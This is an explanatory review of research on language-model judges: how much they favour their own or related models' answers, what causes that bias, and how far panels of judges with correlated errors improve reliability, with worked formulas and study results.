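A judge may also show *self-preference*, a tendency to rate its own output above equally good or better output from others. Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model that often picks its own answers may be right. If a judge solves 90 percent of a set of problems and another model solves 50 percent, even a fair judge will usually pick its own answer.

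### When is a judge right to prefer itself?

Researchers can use questions with known answers to separate good judgement from bias, for example by having a judge compare its own answer with another model's when exactly one of them is right.

| | The judge picks its own answer | The judge picks the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own answer is right | Legitimate self-preference | The judge overlooks its own correct answer |
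| Only the other answer is right | Harmful self-preference | The judge correctly prefers the other model |

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had each of 11 judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compare its own answers with those of seven other models on MATH-500, MMLU and a set of programming problems. The judges saw each pair in both orders and were not told which model had written which answer.

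On MATH-500, when the strongest model, Qwen2.5-72B, picked its own answer, that answer was right 97.3 percent of the time. But when only the other model was right, it still picked its own answer 86.2 percent of the time. Both can be true because strong models are seldom wrong. Suppose a judge's own answer is right on 95 questions and the other model's is right on 5, and the judge picks its own on 93 of the 95 and 4 of the 5. Its self-preference is legitimate in 93 of 97 cases (96 percent), yet it favors its own answer on 80 percent of the questions it got wrong. A judge that always picked its own answer would be right 95 percent of the time, so a high legitimate share reflects a model's ability to solve problems more than its ability to judge answers.

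On mathematics and MMLU, stronger models tended to favor their own wrong answers more often than weaker models did. The pattern was weaker on programming, and it had exceptions. On MATH-500, Llama 3.3 70B picked its own wrong answers 34.3 percent of the time, less often than the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B (57.5 percent), but on MMLU it did so 73.4 percent of the time.

The 86.2 percent figure is also less reliable than it appears. It averages Qwen2.5-72B's scores against seven opponents. Five of those scores were exactly 100 percent, each probably based on a handful of questions. The other two were 53.3 percent against GPT-4o and 50.0 percent against Mistral Small.

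Chen and colleagues then let judges reason before giving a verdict. The table shows how often the judges picked their own wrong answer over a correct one on MATH-500.

| Judge | Immediate verdict | Reasoning first | Related long-reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5 | 22.8 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.3 | 21.2 | 17.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9 | 19.3 | 17.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.5 | 27.0 | 24.0 |
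| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.0 | 56.2 | 34.6 |

The first two columns compare the same model judging the same answers. The third column uses models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. These models wrote their own answers, so they made different errors. The benefit of reasoning was smaller on MMLU, where recalling a fact matters more than working through steps.

### Would the judge have picked any wrong answer?

A judge that got a question wrong may be unable to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote the alternative. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore repeated four earlier studies with a control. They took questions where the judge's answer was wrong, or worse than the alternative, and replaced it with a similarly poor answer from another model. The self-preference is then

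excess = s(own wrong answer) − s(another model's wrong answer),

where s is the probability that the judge prefers that answer to the same better one. Suppose a judge answered $84 to the coat problem and gives its own chain a 55 percent chance against a correct chain. If it gives another model's wrong chain a 50 percent chance, only 5 points count as self-preference.

Only 10.4 percent of the self-preference in the earlier studies exceeded this control, and about half of the results remained statistically significant. The table shows results for five judges on the questions with known answers. The first number is the average probability, in percent, that the judge gave to its own wrong answer, and the excess is in parentheses, in percentage points.

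| Judge | MATH-500 | MMLU | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.9 (−4.7) | 35.5 (+0.3) | 29.6 (+1.0) |
| Gemma 2 27B | 42.7 (+1.4) | 43.2 (+0.9) | 41.0 (+8.4) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7 (+9.4) | 52.8 (+10.3) | 45.0 (+6.6) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.4 (−3.8) | 65.4 (+23.3) | 38.7 (+9.0) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1 (+20.0) | 62.0 (+19.3) | 25.8 (+10.3) |

The 10.4 percent average hides large differences between judges, because negative excesses offset positive ones. For Qwen2.5-72B, about a third of the original effect remained on MATH-500 and MMLU. Most of the reported self-preference therefore came from difficulty with the question, but some strong judges do favour their own mistakes. The estimates for strong models are rough, since Qwen2.5-72B had only 20 usable errors on MATH-500 and 50 on MMLU.

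Reasoning before judging generally makes judges more accurate, but it does not reliably remove self-preference. With the control applied, the excess on MMLU fell for all five judges when they reasoned first. On MATH-500, it rose from 9.4 to 18.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from −2.8 to 18.4 for Qwen2.5-14B. The comparison is rough because the runs with reasoning covered many more wrong answers.

### Measuring and reducing the bias in newer models

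Most everyday requests have no answer key, so *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers of about equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 requests, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers out of ten. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.

Each judge's bias is how often it picked its own answer in both orders, minus how often it picked a given third model's answer in comparable pairs. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74.1 percent of pairs and a third model's in 43.4 percent, a bias of 30.7 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −22.9 points, so it favoured other models' answers. Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured others', and three were close to neutral.

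These results depend on how well the two scoring models measured quality, and their scores had a rank correlation of only 0.66. Requiring judges to answer with a single letter may also have put some of them at a disadvantage. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, both reasoning models, identified clearly better answers only 55 and 51 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

Yang and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by having judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority choice. This lowered self-preference in all four models they tried, by 31.5 percent on average. Asking judges for an explanation before the verdict sometimes raised self-preference slightly.

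The remedy could make judges worse at evaluating reasoning chains, because a wrong chain can rate below a correct one on accuracy and logic but above it on the other three qualities. Yang and colleagues checked that the judges could still recognise clearly better answers, but did not check whether they could pick correct ones. A similar method from Cao and colleagues made judges less accurate on JudgeBench.

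### Recognition, familiarity or the same mistake?

One proposed reason judges favour their own writing is that they recognise it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested this with news summaries. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and two other models 73.5 percent of the time. After training on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could do so more than 90 percent of the time. Among the differently trained versions, those better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more.

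That correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference, and summaries have no answer key to show which is better. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to GPT-4's inferior summaries, the excess was about −18 points on one collection of articles and −23 on the other, so GPT-4 favoured other models' inferior summaries over its own. But the control summaries came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and may have been better than GPT-4's.

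A judge can favour an answer because it is labelled as its own, even if another model wrote it. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, using a task that removed writing style. Ten recent models each picked 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, then rated all the selections from 1 to 7. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the analysis adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. With labels, selections marked as the judge's own averaged about 4.9 and those marked as another model's averaged about 4.5, and the true source made almost no difference.

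Hiding the source is therefore sensible, but it may not be enough when judges read full answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which covers medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, even without knowing who had written it. Showing the models' names reduced this effect by about 8 percent.

Judges may also prefer text that they find predictable. The usual measure is perplexity,

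perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the i-th of n tokens. If it gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and at 0.25 it is 4. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) compares models' verdicts with people's on a large collection of chatbot conversations. Four of six older open models favoured low-perplexity responses, meaning text the model found predictable, more strongly than people did. At a given perplexity, those four treated their own responses and other models' much alike, which suggests that predictability matters more than authorship. GPT-4 showed the strongest self-preference. It agreed with people 94.5 percent of the time when they preferred its response, but only 42.5 percent of the time when they preferred the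 other one. Wataoka and colleagues could not test whether perplexity explained this without access to GPT-4's probabilities.

The third possible cause is that the judge repeats its own mistake. A model that takes the coat's discount from the old price will get $84 again when it checks the answer, and so reject the correct chain. Jin and colleagues' verifiers often repeated their errors when they answered questions about medical images from scratch.

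If this were the only cause, a judge would favour another model's chain that reached the same wrong answer as much as its own. Roytburg and colleagues repeated their control using only such chains. Eight of the 11 judges showed no excess preference for their own version, but Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B still favoured theirs by 8 to 13 points. For these three, the way the chain was written seems to matter as well.

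### Judges and their relatives

If familiar text or shared mistakes cause self-preference, judges should also favour models that resemble them. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four model families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Judges compared answers to open-ended requests, and none judged its own answers.

The same measurement problem arises when comparing model families, because some families' answers are stronger than others. A fair comparison keeps the answers the same and changes the judge. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0 percent of the available support, while the other judges gave them 54.4 percent, a difference of 7.6 points. The Qwen judge gave other families' answers an average of 46 percent, so its scores alone would overstate its bias. Yi's answers were weaker, but the difference was also 7.6 points, with 49.7 percent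 from the Yi judge and 42.1 percent from the others. The Yi judge gave other families' answers about 50 percent, so its scores alone would hide its bias.

All four families gained 3.4 to 8.4 points from having a related judge. Judges also found related text easier to predict, giving its tokens about twice the probability on average. Controlling for predictability reduced the statistical effect of family by 61 percent. This fits the explanation that judges favour familiar text, but predictable text might also be better in ways the judges value.

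The main evidence on questions with right answers comes from two papers on correlated errors. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that judges overstate the accuracy of related models.

Shared mistakes can lead a judge to score a similar model higher without any favoritism. Suppose two solvers each get 70 of 100 questions right, and a judge accepts any answer that matches its own. The judge has the right answer whenever either solver does, but it also shares 15 of the first solver's wrong answers and 5 of the second's. It will then credit the first solver with 85 correct answers and the second with 75.

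Training data can create a similar connection between models from different companies. *Preference leakage* occurs when the judge, or a closely related model, also generated training data for the model being judged. The trained model may learn the judge's phrasing and misconceptions, which the judge may then score favourably. Developers who use the same model to generate training data and measure progress could mistake growing resemblance to that model for improvement.

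### How to choose an outside judge

If one model wrote all the candidate answers, a judge's preference for that model cannot affect which answer it picks, but the judge can still pick a wrong one if it is prone to the same errors. If different models wrote them, a judge related to only one of those models gives that model an advantage. Models from different companies are not necessarily independent, so it is worth checking whether one was trained on the other's outputs.

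An outside judge also has to be good enough. In Chen and colleagues' tests, models that solved problems more accurately also tended to judge answers more accurately, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90. A weak outside judge could therefore introduce more errors than it avoids. However, the judges in those tests were always assessing their own answers, which makes strong solvers look like better judges than they may be.

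The most direct way to test whether an unrelated judge is worth using is to give every candidate judge the same right and wrong reasoning chains from the solvers in question, then compare how many wrong chains each judge accepts and how many right ones it rejects.

When the only capable judge also wrote one of the candidate answers, its verdicts against its own answer are more informative than those in favour. In the earlier example, the judge's own answer was right on 95 questions and wrong on 5, so the odds that it was right were 19 to 1. A verdict in its favour raises those odds only to 93 to 4, or about 23 to 1. A verdict against it lowers them to 2 to 1, so those are the cases to send to a person or another judge.

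## Is a panel of judges more reliable than one judge?

In a panel of judges, several models assess the same answer separately, and a program takes the majority verdict or the average score. The members judge other models' work, unlike voters who solve the problem themselves. A panel can reduce the effect of one judge's quirks, including its self-preference, but only if the other members don't share them.

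### Three small judges against one large one

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known proposal for using a panel. It replaces one large judge, GPT-4, with three smaller models from different families: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

In the main test, each judge read a factual question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and decided whether the model's answer was correct. Verga and colleagues measured agreement with human annotators by Cohen's kappa,

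κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement that chance would produce. If a judge and a person agree on 90 percent of answers, and chance would give 60 percent, κ is 0.75. The table shows κ on three collections of questions.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
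| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three small judges | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets, but it was hardly better than its best member, and on HotpotQA Haiku by itself beat the panel. GPT-4 also had a poor prompt for this task. When Verga and colleagues added an instruction not to overthink, GPT-4's κ on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725. They suspect that GPT-4 had been using its own knowledge when it only had to compare two answers.

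The panel's scores favored particular models less. Verga and colleagues compared the accuracy each judge gave various models with the accuracy people gave them. Across two sets of questions that take several searches to answer, the differences had a standard deviation of 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5. The panel also cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4 Turbo at the prices of the time. It suits someone who doesn't know which judge is best, since the best one changed from test to test.

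All these judges had a reference answer to compare with, and Verga and colleagues left mathematics and reasoning to later work.

### Which errors does averaging remove?

Judges make three kinds of error. Random errors come and go when the same judge rereads the same answer, model-specific errors recur in one judge but not in others, and shared errors recur in all judges. Asking one judge repeatedly reduces only the random errors. Asking different judges also reduces the model-specific errors, but neither method reduces the shared ones.

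Some errors are specific to a model, such as being too strict or too generous. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers rated the same 150 research papers. Four of them gave 80 to 99 percent of the papers a "weak accept" or better, while Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet did so for 7 to 17 percent. Averaging the ratings of generous and strict reviewers cancels some of the error, but with four generous reviewers out of six, the panel's average will probably still be generous.

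To see how much averaging can achieve, suppose that every judge's error has variance σ² and that any two judges' errors correlate at ρ. The average of k judges then has an error variance of

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k].

With ρ = 0.3, three judges reduce the variance to 53 percent of a single judge's and nine judges reduce it to 38 percent. No number of judges can bring it below 30 percent.

The judges' scores alone don't reveal the error they share. If three judges all take the coat's discount from the old price, they will all approve chain B. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that judges with a large shared error may hardly disagree, while judges with harmless individual errors may disagree a lot. Telling these two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as a set of known answers, or extra assumptions.

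### How to count the independent judges

Setting the panel's variance equal to σ²/n, the variance for n independent judges, gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth. The formula is the same as for averages of correlated estimates:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Finding ρ requires running every judge on questions with known answers, scoring each error as 1 and each correct verdict as 0, and averaging the correlations between all pairs of judges.

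Kohli (2026) did this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* for nine judges from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the first task in the table below, the average correlation was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. A panel of five of these judges was worth 1.96 on average. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

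| Task | Average correlation | Effective judges | Panel accuracy (%) | Best single judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7 | 84.2 |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7 | 91.2 |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7 | 95.5 |

In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two hypotheses. RewardBench, which has the judge choose between two responses, comes closest to judging reasoning chains, and there the panel was nearly three points worse than its best member. (Kohli identified the best member from the same questions, which favors it slightly.)

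Using judges from different developers did little to prevent shared errors. The three pairs with the most similar errors all paired models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Removing Gemini raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 points. Having the judges reason step by step raised the average correlation on MNLI to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2 percent.

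Some of this correlation arises because some questions are more contentious than others. On the first three tasks, the "correct" label is whatever most of 100 people chose, and people were often divided. Kohli also simulated human panels by drawing ten of the 100 labels at random for each question. These panels were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, although their errors correlated only because the questions differed in how contentious they were. A panel can therefore be worth far fewer independent judges than it has members even if they share no misconception. However, the models' numbers were lower still, and on the 179 MNLI questions where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent ones.

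How many votes a panel is worth also depends on what the panel is for. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 judges on the same three tasks and found them worth 1.97 to 2.23 votes when they scored verdicts as right or wrong. When they measured how closely the split among the judges matched the split among people, the panel was worth 2.3 to 3.8 human labels. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two strong judges that duplicated each other's errors with weaker ones raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points, but choosing the swaps requires labelled questions.

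As with voters, the average correlation between judges doesn't determine how accurate their majority will be. The effective number of judges is more useful for detecting redundancy than for predicting accuracy.

### When two models accept the same false claim

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models, the smallest possible panel. They asked 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, to judge whether the same claims were true or false. The claims came from five datasets, which included simple facts, common misconceptions and film reviews. A false agreement occurs when both models in a pair accept a false claim.

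If the two models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and their errors correlate at ρ, the rate of false agreement is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)].

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Suppose each model accepts 20 percent of false claims and ρ is 0.3. Both models then accept 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 8.8 percent of false claims. Reducing ρ to 0.2 lowers this to 7.2 percent, while instead reducing each model's error rate to 15 percent lowers it to 6.1 percent. Making judges more accurate can therefore reduce shared errors more than making them more independent.

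Gorbett and colleagues also tried using probes instead of the models' answers. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states. To build one kind, they ran a model on claims already labelled true or false and averaged its hidden states for each group. The probe classifies a new claim by where its hidden state falls along the direction from one average to the other, with the midpoint as the cutoff. A probe might pick up information in the hidden states that doesn't appear in the model's answer. Two models might also give the same wrong answer for different internal reasons, in which case their probes would differ more often than their answers do.

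The models' ordinary answers produced false agreement on 30.2 percent of the false claims, partly because the models accepted claims too readily. Gorbett and colleagues corrected for this by making each model accept as many claims as its probe did. False agreement among the answers then fell to 13.3 percent, compared with 9.1 percent among the probes.

The probes were more accurate than the models' answers, but their errors weren't more independent. If errors were independent, they would have overlapped on 9.3 percent of false claims with answers and 5.4 percent with probes. The actual overlap exceeded these figures by similar amounts, 4.0 percentage points with answers and 3.7 with probes. The correlation between errors was 0.25 with answers and 0.28 with probes, a difference that could be chance. With a second kind of probe, errors were clearly more correlated than with answers. The accuracy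 comparison also favors the probes, because they were trained on labelled claims, while the models answered without examples and with their reasoning modes off.

Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between probe errors from 0.36 to 0.26 but had little effect on false agreement. The rate of false agreement was 9.8 percent within families and 8.9 percent between them with the first kind of probe, and 8.4 and 8.9 percent with the second. Across individual pairs, the rate ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so testing a particular pair of judges is far more useful than checking that they come from different families.

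Checking for contradictions can reveal some shared errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. After the correction for saying yes too readily, this check found 30 to 78 percent of the false agreements between models' answers, depending on the dataset. It can't find a shared error if both models accept the wrong claim and reject its opposite, as two judges with the same misconception about the coat's discount would.

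### Do specialised judges err in different places?

A judge that works differently might make different mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in September and October. They compared two typed decision models (Jev and Perplexity's Decider), which return probabilities instead of text, with three inexpensive language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). All five had the same 5,003 judgements to make on material such as chemistry answers, learners' essays and chatbot replies. For each one, they decided whether the work met a criterion or rated it on a scale.

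On the cases where Jev was most confident and wrong, 96.0 percent of the language models' verdicts repeated its wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been 50.3 percent. For the Decider, the corresponding figures were 86.5 and 47.9 percent.

This limits how much combining the two kinds of judge can help. In a cascade, the decision model decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a language model. Rao and Callison-Burch found that such cascades beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even when they used the human labels to choose the best confidence cutoff. The decision models can still save money, because the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much and were significantly more accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons with either decision model.

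The overlap is less surprising for the Decider, which is a fine-tuned version of a language model, Qwen3.8-27B. Some of the overlap may also arise because the judges and the human raters applied different standards. On six of the seven tests with rating scales, Jev and all three language models gave lower average ratings than people did, perhaps because the human raters followed conventions that the written criteria didn't mention. On the essays, Jev matched the human rating only 13.4 percent of the time. If all four judges are stricter than the human raters, the study counts this as a shared error, even if none of them misread the essay.

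### Eight AI reviewers for one research paper

*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei et al., December 2026) tested panels on a longer task, reviewing research papers. The study used 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences from 2021 to 2025, along with their human reviews and final decisions. Up to eight models from different families reviewed each paper.

A single model's ratings agreed with human reviewers' ratings about as well as another person's did. Eight models together did only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their errors were two to four times as correlated as people's errors. Their combined reviews also left out 33 to 47 percent of the weaknesses that the human reviewers raised. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including a more varied panel and an instruction not to conform. None both made the models' judgements independent and improved the panel's scores.

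Discussion didn't help either. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the models' ratings moved closer together after they read each other's reviews, but no closer to the human ratings. Debates between solvers can also increase agreement without improving accuracy.

Nine models then took the role of final decision-maker. All nine disagreed with the conference's real decision on 11.2 percent of submissions when they read the AI reviews, and on 5.8 percent when they read the human reviews. This comparison favors the human reviews because the people who made the real decisions had also read those reviews.

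The merit of a paper can't be checked against an answer key the way a mathematical answer can. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites a study in which two panels of people assessed the same 65 medical grant proposals. Agreement between the panels was low (κ = 0.23), whether the members discussed the proposals or only averaged their scores. In another study it cites, discussion made members of the same panel agree more with each other but made separate panels agree less, so people can also converge without becoming more reliable.

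The models may therefore be right in some of the cases that count as errors. Wei and colleagues' main measure of missed weaknesses also gives no credit for problems that only the models noticed. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (2026), King and Worthington report that, on every measure they could construct, AI reviews were better than those of well-paid human experts. That finding concerns the quality of individual reviews, though, and excellent reviews can all miss the same flaw.

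### When should a unanimous panel reassure?

Unanimity is evidence that a verdict is right, but weaker evidence than the number of judges suggests. Kohli's nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the 1,000 MNLI questions and were right on 90.9 percent of those, compared with 63.1 percent of the rest. If the judges had been independent, their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong about 0.02 percent of the time, rather than 9.1 percent. In *ReviewMap* (2026), three leading models classified 470 peer-review comments. They matched the most common human label on 94.7 percent of the 430 comments where all three agreed, and on 57.5 percent of the other 40.

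How much a unanimous acceptance is worth depends on how often all the judges accept the same wrong solution. Suppose that half of a solver's solutions are right, and that each of three judges accepts 80 percent of the right ones and 20 percent of the wrong ones. If the judges were independent, all three would accept 51.2 percent of the right solutions and 0.8 percent of the wrong ones, so a unanimously accepted solution would be right 98 percent of the time. If their errors overlapped so much that all three accepted 60 percent of the right solutions and 10 percent of the wrong ones, it would be right only 86 percent of the time. Each judge's own error rates are the same in both cases, so measuring those rates wouldn't reveal the difference.

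A unanimous verdict should reassure a user most when the panel has been right on similar questions with known answers and its judges decided separately. It should count for much less if the judges discussed the question first or all read the same misleading material. For example, after reading the same AI reviews, Wei and colleagues' nine decision-makers all recommended accepting a paper that the conference had rejected. When they read the human reviews instead, most agreed with the rejection.

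*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) plants errors in otherwise sound scientific papers, so the correct answers are known, and uses a panel of models to decide whether each AI review found the planted error. On one astrophysics paper, the panel agreed with a human annotator on 127 of 132 decisions. In all five disagreements, the panel credited a review with finding the error and the annotator did not. This suggests that the judges share a lenient bias, which adding more judges of the same kind wouldn't correct. With only one annotator, however, the mistakes could also be the annotator's.

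Some systems accept a solution only if every judge does, a rule that *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) tests on database queries. Under this rule, an extra judge can never increase false acceptances, but it can increase false rejections. If the new judge shares the others' errors, it removes few wrong solutions and may still reject some correct ones. For database queries, running the query and looking at the result is a better check, and the study uses it to grade its juries.
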